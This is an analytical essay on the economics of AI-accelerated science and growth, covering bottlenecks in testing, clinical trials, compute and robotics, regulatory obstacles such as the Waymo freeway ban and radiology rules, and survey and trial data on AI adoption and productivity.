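Early evidence suggests that testing is already becoming the slow step for many scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

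A laboratory's backlog can grow even as its research speeds up, for example if it tests twice as many ideas as before but thinks of three times as many. Still, the growing backlogs suggest that many of these scientists would now gain more from help with testing than from more ideas. However, the survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and the quarter whose backlog shrank may be getting help with testing too.

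Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI surpasses people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. It concludes that the things still scarce would include physical evidence, the choice of what to test, and institutions with the authority to accept a result.

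The problem is much smaller in fields where computers can check the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that such fields will speed up first, giving the example of theoretical computer science, where programs such as Lean can verify proofs automatically. Oettl contrasts software with drugs and chips in slides for a talk, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026). An AI system can write and test a program thousands of times without making anything physical, but someone has to make a drug or a chip before testing it.

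This difference helps MacAskill and Moorhouse's case because they average progress across fields, so faster progress in mathematics and software can make up for slower progress in medicine. But a "century in a decade" reached this way would produce far fewer new drugs and machines than most people would expect from the phrase.

### How long one drug takes

Rentosertib shows how these delays affect a single drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to find it as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. It called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug produced using generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

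Part of that time is biological, because the scarring reduces a patient's breathing gradually and researchers have to wait until the treated and untreated groups differ. Large trials in this disease typically follow each patient for about a year. AI could shorten the wait only by finding an earlier sign, perhaps in the blood or on a scan, that reliably predicts what will happen to the lungs.

Most of the other two or three years is spent on procedures such as signing up hospitals, finding patients, checking their records and waiting for regulators to review the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients, which staff now do largely by hand.

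Biology also affects how much procedure there is, because a trial of a weak drug needs more patients. A common rule of thumb is

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the usual variation between patients (its standard deviation). If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 people. If d is 0.8, 25 are enough to detect the benefit, though researchers would still want more in order to find rare side effects.

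Amodei thinks that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he argues that two months would have been enough. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

The vaccines are a favourable example, however, because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months, and researchers could soon tell whether the vaccines worked. Trials take longer when a disease is slow. Drugs against ageing are the extreme case, because their effects could take decades to appear. Amodei therefore hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would show sooner whether a drug works.

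Trial length matters most when each drug builds on what people learned from the last. A decade has room for only two rounds of four-year final trials, but ten rounds if each trial takes one year. Amodei thinks radical progress would need just "a few tries".

### What happens if only the thinking gets faster

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, provides a way to calculate how much such bottlenecks matter. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. The tasks combine like the weak links in an economy. His main examples assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for which the largest possible speed-up from making some tasks free is

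speed-up = 1 / (share of research spending on all the other tasks)²

He takes machines and other non-labour costs to be about a third of research spending. If every machine became infinitely productive while people worked as before, the remaining tasks, which account for two thirds of spending, would limit research to 2.25 times its current speed. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, because the rest involves physical equipment, research would go 1.44 times as fast as it does now.

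AI that also takes over human tasks has a much larger effect. Jones calculates four of the figures below, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up if all equipment becomes infinitely productive | Largest speed-up if physical equipment does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
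| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | No limit | 36 times |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires research to go about ten times as fast. To achieve that, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks if equipment also became infinitely productive, or about 78% if physical equipment did not improve. Jones concludes that millions of cheap geniuses in a data centre would not be enough if more than half of human research tasks required work in the physical world.

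A tenfold speed-up at the start would also fade as ideas became harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires research effort to be about 600 times higher by the end of the decade. Even if AI did all the human work for free, progress per dollar would rise only 36-fold, as the table's last column shows. The remaining factor of about 17 would have to come from more spending, mostly on equipment. Research and development now accounts for around 3% of output, so spending 17 times as much would use about half of today's economy. By then the economy should be at least 3.5 times larger, so the share would be about 14%.

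This combination of the two models is rough because it ignores changes in the price of equipment. But it suggests that physical bottlenecks make a compressed decade expensive rather than impossible, as long as AI and robots can do nearly all the human work, including at the laboratory bench.

These results depend heavily on the assumed elasticity. Jones took it partly from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated how different people's contributions combine, but those of machines and people might combine differently. Like Charles Jones, he points to computers, which have sped up calculation enormously without speeding up economics as much.

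### Do AI researchers need more computing power?

AI research also faces these limits, even though its product is software. Testing an idea about AI often means training a model, which takes chips and sometimes days. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its products.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more researchers could make up for less computing power. In their main model, extra researchers could do so quite easily. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest AI systems. In that model, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was close to zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra chips. The answer therefore depends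 on whether results from small experiments apply reliably to large models, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 calculate whether AI could speed up its own development indefinitely without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities to get the strength of the feedback loop:

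- how much algorithms improve for a given rise in research effort, which they put at about 1
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes one point more capable on an index that Epoch AI compiles from benchmarks
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5 on the same scale

Progress would accelerate by itself if the product were above 1. To reach that threshold, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive while the company's models gained about 16 points. That works out at 9% a point and a feedback strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but that the effect of each point is increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for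 AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Tadepalli (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for an intelligence explosion. AI has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and the computing it needs for the tasks it already does has to keep falling. Otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among more and more tasks, leaving less for each. Both requirements held in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency requirement was the more restrictive in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations cover only the range of published estimates.

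Neither paper settles whether experiments will hold AI research back. Tadepalli leaves out computing for experiments, so the 49% applies only if experiments are not a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues include this computing in their theory but have too little data to estimate its effect separately.

If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, AI research can grow no faster than its supply of computing power. This would prevent an explosion driven by software alone, but progress could still be rapid because computing power is growing very fast.

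### Chips, power stations and data centres

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse judged in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into limits on power and other inputs. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth they report since 2010, that would take about six years. A compressed decade that began in 2035 might therefore start after the easiest growth in computing was over, as their slow case assumes.

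Electricity supply grows more slowly than computing capacity. Solar power benefits from mass production, and MacAskill and Moorhouse report that it has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976. Even that averages only about 27% a year, or a doubling roughly every three years, while AI computing is doubling about five times as fast. Computing can outpace electricity supply for a while because newer chips do more work per watt and data centres can buy power that would have gone to other customers. After that, computing can grow only as fast as the power supply and chip efficiency allow.

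A large data centre typically takes a year or two to build and a power station several years, but companies can build many at once. Construction time therefore delays new capacity more than it limits the total. Local opposition can stop a project altogether. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

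### Robots that build robots

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to overcome shortages of laboratories, factories and power stations by building more of them. Machines have never multiplied without limit because people had to make and operate each one. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, and output would no longer depend on the number of human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this process to produce an industrial explosion.

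Estimates based on current production rates suggest that output could double every few years, or even every few months. If the world started with 100,000 capable robots and needed a billion, it would take about 13 doublings to get there. That would take 13 years at one doubling a year, but just over three years at one every three months. Only the faster rate would let robots remove the other bottlenecks early enough to matter within a compressed decade.

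In early 2025, they judged that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as a very drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to lower the cost of robots, as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. They grant that growth would be gradual at first because people would have to help build the early robots, though AI could design the machines and direct the workers.

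If such robots are possible, there is a strong case that industry could eventually become self-expanding, since this only requires machines to do what people already do. The case for doubling in months is much weaker, because a complete industrial system includes mines, chip factories and power stations as well as robots, and it cannot keep doubling faster than its slowest essential part. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the possibility of even faster growth by pointing to living things that copy themselves within days or weeks, but living things can reproduce without building facilities such as chip factories.

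### Delays and ceilings

Most of these constraints are delays, and only a few are permanent ceilings.

| Constraint | Duration or rate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on cells | Days or weeks per round | Delay, repeated at each step |
| Experiments on animals | Months per round | Delay, repeated at each step |
| Final trial and approval of rentosertib | Three to four years, with about one year of follow-up per patient | Delay, partly procedural |
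| Data centres and power stations | One to several years each | Delay |
| AI computing capacity | Grows about 3.3-fold a year | Limit on the rate of growth |
| Robot production | Might double in months or years | Limit on the rate of growth |
| Heat from energy use on Earth | Dangerous warming long before energy use matches incoming sunlight | Permanent ceiling |
| Chaotic systems | Even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead | Permanent ceiling |

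A delay that happens only once postpones the compressed decade without slowing progress within it. If AI designed a thousand good drugs in 2035 and each needed four years of trials, they would all arrive in 2039, and the next year's thousand would arrive in 2040. A delay that recurs at every step is more serious, because it limits how many steps fit into ten years. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for work such as research on ageing, where scientists may need the result of one long study before they can design the next.

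Physical limits are too high to constrain growth within a single decade. Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times current energy use. Even at 30% growth a year, energy use would take nearly 18 years to reach that level. Heat would become a problem later. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, roughly 5,000 times what people use now, the planet would warm by tens of degrees.

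## Limits set by law, liability and organisations

Part of the time it takes to approve a drug comes from rules rather than biology. Rules and institutions can also delay the use of a technology that already works, because someone with the power to refuse must first agree.

| Obstacle | Who can block | What would remove the block |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Regulators | Evidence that satisfies them, or a new type of licence |
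| Liability | Insurers and company lawyers | A seller that promises to pay for its product's mistakes, or a law that says who pays |
| Required human sign-off | Legislators and public insurers | A change in the law or in payment rules |
| Procurement | Purchasing and security departments | Standard contracts and shared test results |
| Professional resistance | Unions and professional bodies | Compensation, or customers who can go elsewhere |
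| Voter resistance | Mayors, governors and legislatures | Benefits that voters notice |
| Many parties must agree | Any one of them | A body with authority to decide, or a new firm that does every step itself |

Procurement is slow partly because good results in one place may not carry over to another. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that the accuracy of medical-imaging software can fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from a new hospital. A careful hospital therefore has to test the software again before buying it.

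To illustrate the last row of the table, suppose a change needs the consent of ten parties, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 35%. If they vote again every year, the change takes about three years on average. But a party that is sure to lose from the change may have almost no chance of agreeing, and further votes won't help until someone compensates it or takes away its veto.

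### Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has a very good safety record and still faces both kinds of obstacle. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. In November its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

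The company's estimate holds up fairly well. It raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The institute's study covered nearly 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

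On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

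The ban and the safety record are compatible. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how safe its cars are on the roads that California closed to them. All the cars also run the same software, so a fault that sends one into a work zone can send others there too. A low average crash rate does not rule out that danger to road workers. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so this is an ordinary delay.

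*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions were keeping Waymo out of New York, although it was operating in ten other American cities. The next month, researchers at Hunter College published a study that found Waymo's cars less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but retracted it after the company pointed out serious errors. According to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026), their revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes, though the team's leader still sees problems.

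After a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). More safety data would do little to win over drivers who expect to lose their jobs, since a safer robotaxi is, if anything, a bigger threat to their income.

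### Why radiologists are still busy

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. The United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did then. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Government statisticians expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*). Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images.

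Pay is better evidence of demand for radiologists than the number of jobs. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so weaker demand might lower wages before it reduced employment. Mousa, using a different survey, puts average pay in 2025 at 48% above its 2015 level. American consumer prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so buying power rose by nearer 10%. This modest rise suggests that demand has not collapsed.

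One explanation is that the software doesn't work well enough in hospitals. An earlier generation failed this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved software for reading mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying doctors extra to use it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But researchers found that doctors at seven clinics that had adopted it ordered 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare withdrew the extra payment in 2018. Here public institutions sped up the spread of a technology when they probably should have waited.

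A second explanation is legal. The FDA asks makers of software that assists a doctor to show only that it matches products already on sale. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, and has to recognise and refuse any scan it can't handle reliably. Developers who retrain a model need new approval. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists would lose part of its income. Many malpractice insurers also don't cover diagnoses that software makes alone. The forum essay covers ten AI radiology products. Patients could not legally use any of them by themselves, and only one had a billing code, which a doctor could use only in combination with human work.

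The essay concludes that radiology is therefore a poor guide to jobs without such protection. That seems right but, as one commenter replied, some of these rules may exist because the software isn't good enough. The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point about insurance. A faulty program can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, so an insurer that refuses to cover it is responding to a real risk, which changing the law would not remove.

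The third explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36% of radiologists' time. If software did all of that reading, each radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients. Demand could absorb that increase. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists read scans much faster, but use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008 and nobody was laid off. However, a reader of Mousa's article objected that the 36% comes from a workday that includes teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. For a radiologist who spends 60% of the day on images, the limit would be 2.5 times as many patients, which would be much harder for demand to absorb.

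All three explanations are probably true, but their importance has changed. For most of the past decade each program looked for one or two conditions in one type of scan, so no hospital could have replaced a radiologist even if the law had allowed it. Sign-off rules matter more as the software gets better, and Europe may soon provide a test of how much. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara won certification in September 2026 to report normal breast scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist checking them. The law was an important obstacle if screening programmes there soon need fewer radiologists, and probably wasn't if they keep them all.

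American regulators are moving more cautiously. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft radiology reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026; company statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up review but isn't approval. Both programs write drafts, so presumably a doctor will still sign the reports.

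Companies can remove the liability problem if they trust their product. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, may legally work without a doctor. Its maker promises to reimburse clinics for damages from a wrong diagnosis, provided they followed the FDA label. Such a promise is affordable for a narrow product with a known error rate, but would be much riskier for a system that reads every kind of scan.

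### Cowen's slow half of the economy

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks institutions like these will hold back the whole economy. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he argues that government and the sectors it subsidises will not adopt AI quickly or use it well. He also expects Baumol's cost disease to increase those sectors' share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI won't move the GDP needle as fast as hoped* (2026), he included government, nonprofits, higher education and much of healthcare in this slow-adopting group, which he estimated at about half of GDP.

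He adds that people become the limiting factor within firms too. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients depends on the rate of approvals. Someone who can barely tell one model from its successor will get little extra from the better one.

Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he calls "very much a guess". His guess has hardly changed while AI has improved greatly. It was a quarter to a half of a point in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), and in a 2026 keynote he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5% (New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026)). In the interview he allowed that a full point was possible. An extra half point would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be. Keeping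 the same estimate is consistent with his view, since he says he is optimistic about the technology and doubts only how fast people can absorb it. But progress in AI can then hardly be evidence against his view, which is also true of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis.

The slow sectors alone do not produce such a small number. Suppose half of the economy grows by 1% a year regardless of AI, while AI raises growth in the other half to 20%, and the elasticity of substitution between the halves is 0.5, so that neither can easily replace the other.

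| Years since the speed-up | Fast half's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3% | 1.6% |

Growth fades, as Cowen expects, but only after output has nearly doubled in ten years. His forecast of half a point of extra growth requires AI to raise growth in the fast half by only about one point. So the forecast depends mostly on his claim that people will hold back even the firms that want to use AI. That claim is convincing while AI assists a person, but much less convincing for work that AI can do from start to finish.

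He also points to America's long record of roughly 2% annual growth. In 2023 he argued that the rise of South Korea, China and India added huge numbers of researchers to the world economy without noticeably raising American growth. But those countries grew much faster than 2% for decades while they caught up, so institutions can cope with rapid change, at least when there is a richer country to copy.

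### Competition and new firms

Cowen's critics reply that slow organisations will lose out to fast ones. This happened in shipping. The first American container ship sailed in 1956, and dockworkers fought containers because a few people with a crane could replace large gangs. On the Pacific coast, employers bought the union's consent in 1960 by paying into a fund for pensions and guaranteed wages. London dockers refused for about two years to handle containers at a new terminal. Much of the trade went to Felixstowe, a small port outside the national scheme that protected dockers' jobs, and Felixstowe became Britain's largest container port.

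This kind of competition depends on customers being able to go elsewhere. A company can buy software from another country, and a government that restricts AI in its factories or its army has to worry about rivals that don't. But a commuter in New York gains nothing from robotaxis in Phoenix, and parents can't send a child to a kindergarten abroad. Competition is therefore weakest in many of the sectors Cowen expects to be slow.

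New firms can avoid a different obstacle, the way existing companies divide up their work. Lecture notes from a New York University course, arpitrage's *AI*, describe research by Demirer and colleagues on jobs with many steps. AI helps most when it can do many steps in a row. If a person has to do every second step, handing the work back and forth uses up much of the gain. A firm may therefore gain little from AI until it rearranges the steps, and then gain a great deal. Rearranging them is hard for a large public company, which has about ten layers of management on average, but a new firm can arrange its work to suit AI from the start.

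In an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, researchers told some of them how other firms had reorganised around AI. The start-ups that were told found 44% more uses for AI and sought 39.5% less outside capital than the rest, while their demand for workers stayed the same. So part of the delay comes from firms not knowing how to reorganise around AI, which is easy to fix. But the result may not carry over to a hospital or a ministry, because start-ups have few managers who can object. A clinic that relied on AI alone would also face the same payment rules as its older competitors.

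Companies can automate some work without anyone's permission. Mousa reports that machines already make 94% of content-moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. AI research is similar, because companies need no licence to use AI on their own code. If the lightly regulated half of the economy really grew by 20% a year, it would become large enough to transform living standards even if the other half barely grew, as the table shows.

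Laws may also change when keeping them does too much harm. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines quickly because almost everyone could see the harm a delay would do. The benefits of robotaxis are harder to see, since nobody knows who would have been hurt in a crash that didn't happen, but drivers can see that their jobs are at risk. Large gains do not automatically overcome such opposition, but they make it easier to pay for a settlement like the one the Pacific dockworkers accepted.

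### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how long resistance can last. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and plants took longer to build. Utilities had started cancelling reactors before the accident, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected, so regulation was not the only cause of the decline.

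France used similar reactors but raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from less than a tenth in 1974 to about three quarters by 1990. The central government wanted the plants, a single state-owned utility built them, and local opponents had few ways to block construction. The physics and most of the engineering were the same, so much of the difference must have come from institutions and from France's lack of cheap coal and gas.

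The American slowdown in nuclear construction was also self-reinforcing, because builders who stop building lose their skills, and the next plant then takes longer and costs more. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original budget.

A ban on using an AI system could be hard to lift if it also prevents people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. California avoided this problem by letting Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the company can collect data and test its fixes. Narayanan notes that regulation can speed up diffusion as well as slow it. For example, a US law passed in 2000 helped online business spread by making electronic signatures valid.

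A limit on AI use is most likely to last when people object to the machine itself rather than to its mistakes. Many voters may want human judges even if tests show that software makes fairer decisions. One country can require human judges for as long as its voters want them, because its courts don't compete with those of other countries. A limit on AI research would be much harder to maintain, because companies could move the work abroad. The governments of all the leading AI countries would have to agree to the limit and keep enforcing it.

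## What adoption and productivity data show so far

If lags, weak links and institutions are slowing AI's effects, its gains should be large on single tasks and much smaller in the national accounts. US data through late 2026 fit this pattern. But the first years of a very large change could look the same, so both sides of the debate over a rapid transition cite the same figures.

### Many users, few hours

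The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI since August 2024. Between then and May 2026, the share of adults under 65 who use it rose from 45% to 62%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share of workers who use it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

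These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Measures of how much people use it are far lower. In the table, the daily figure is Gallup's and the rest come from the survey by Bick and his colleagues, whose data on hours appear in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure, United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | May 2026 | 62% |
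| Workers who use it for their job | May 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Workers who use AI at work every day | February 2026 | 13% |
| Working hours in which people used it | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The last row relies on people's own estimates. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many extra hours the same work would have taken without AI. The estimated saving averages a little over two hours in a 40-hour week among workers who used AI that week. Since late 2024, the saving has grown each year by about half a percentage point of all working hours, though it hardly rose in the latest quarter.

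We can check Acemoglu's inputs against these numbers. Work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 without it, a saving of 26%, almost the same as the 27% he took from experiments. But he expected firms to use AI on tasks worth 4.6% of the economy after ten years, and workers already report using it on about 8% of their work. With his labour share of 53%, their savings would add about 1.2% to TFP, nearly twice his upper limit for the whole decade. This estimate assumes that workers judge their savings correctly and turn the saved time into extra output, and there are reasons to doubt both.

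AI use is also limited within jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them, and that share doesn't exceed 70% for any task. Computer scientists use AI most (87%) and animal caretakers least (5%). Only 17% of medical secretaries use it, although 61% would be expected from ratings of what AI can do. This gap fits the idea that privacy rules and the consequences of errors hold back use.

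Among workers in similar jobs, experience with AI seems to explain more of the difference in how much they use it than age, education or sex does. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. Some of them may have started early because their work suited AI. But if learning is even part of the reason, people will keep using AI for more tasks for years, even if the models don't improve.

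### How many firms use AI?

Surveys of firms disagree much more than surveys of workers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. Two surveys of executives, both published in 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, found far higher rates. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs and other executives, and more than half said their firms had already invested in AI. The other survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that around 70% of firms used AI.

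Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who worked on the larger survey, thinks the Census figure is too low because junior employees often fill in the form and don't know what the rest of the firm does. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Balsinde, 2026) summarises his talk. Firm size probably also contributes to the gap. Most American firms are tiny, and the Census rate counts a shop with three employees as much as a bank, whereas the firms in Bloom's survey have about 250 employees on average. Allen reports that the Census rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the Census Bureau changed its method, although Bloom described it as flat.

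Even firms that have adopted AI mostly spend little on it. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues has 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. That is around $300 per employee, roughly the price of a basic chatbot subscription.

### Faster than the PC, at least at home

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared how quickly generative AI, personal computers and the internet spread after each technology's first mass-market product. They found that overall use of generative AI has spread faster than either of the other two, but that its use at work has spread only about as fast as the PC's.

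Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* similarly compares ChatGPT's adoption with that of older household technologies, including electricity and the telephone. If ChatGPT had followed their trend, it would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and another two and a half to reach 30%. Instead, 10% of Americans were using it weekly after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

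The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the IBM PC cost more than $1,500 when it went on sale in 1981, while ChatGPT was free on devices people already owned. This explains why AI spread quickly, but it also means that trying AI is weak evidence of how much people value it. Use at work is a fairer comparison, and AI has no lead over the PC there.

Payment is a better test of value. In January 2024, about 5.5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. Epoch AI's figures show the share falling to 4% by April 2025, and AI Frontier's numbers for February 2026 put it back at about 5.6%, or 50 million of 900 million weekly users. So the large growth in paying users came almost entirely from growth in total users. Use per person seems to have grown too. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user rose up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024, partly because the models'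 answers got longer.

Revenue from businesses is also growing fast, and Todd's figure of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 includes it. That figure is under 0.1% of world output. It is also small compared with the value of the time that workers report saving. Americans earn roughly $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, so 2.2% of their working time is worth more than $300 billion. Either AI is worth far more than its users pay for it, or people overestimate how much time it saves them.

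### Trials of AI at work

Controlled trials avoid that problem by measuring what people do. The economist Alex Imas reviews more than a dozen of them in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and most found gains.

The most impressive result comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the trial, AI helped decide how closely people needed to look, and readings fell by 44% while cancers found at screening rose by 29%. Cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 93 to 82. That drop could be chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not cause doctors to miss more tumours. In three trials at large companies with nearly 5,000 software developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, but their code also failed to build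 more often.

Other trials found no gain or a loss:

- METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. With early-2025 AI tools they took 19% longer, but afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.
- Researchers gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser for five months. It had no significant effect on average profits. Owners who were already doing well gained about 15%, while weaker ones lost 8% to 10%.
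- In a trial with 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. They then scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for the others.

The METR trial was small and its tools are now old, so it is a poor guide to how much AI helps programmers in late 2026. Its more lasting finding is that skilled programmers badly misjudged their own speed. If other workers make similar mistakes, the estimate of 2.2% of hours saved is much too high.

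A trial can take more than a year to run and publish, so this evidence comes from systems well behind the current ones. It probably understates what AI agents can now do on suitable tasks. But researchers tend to choose suitable tasks and train people to use the tool, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary offices.

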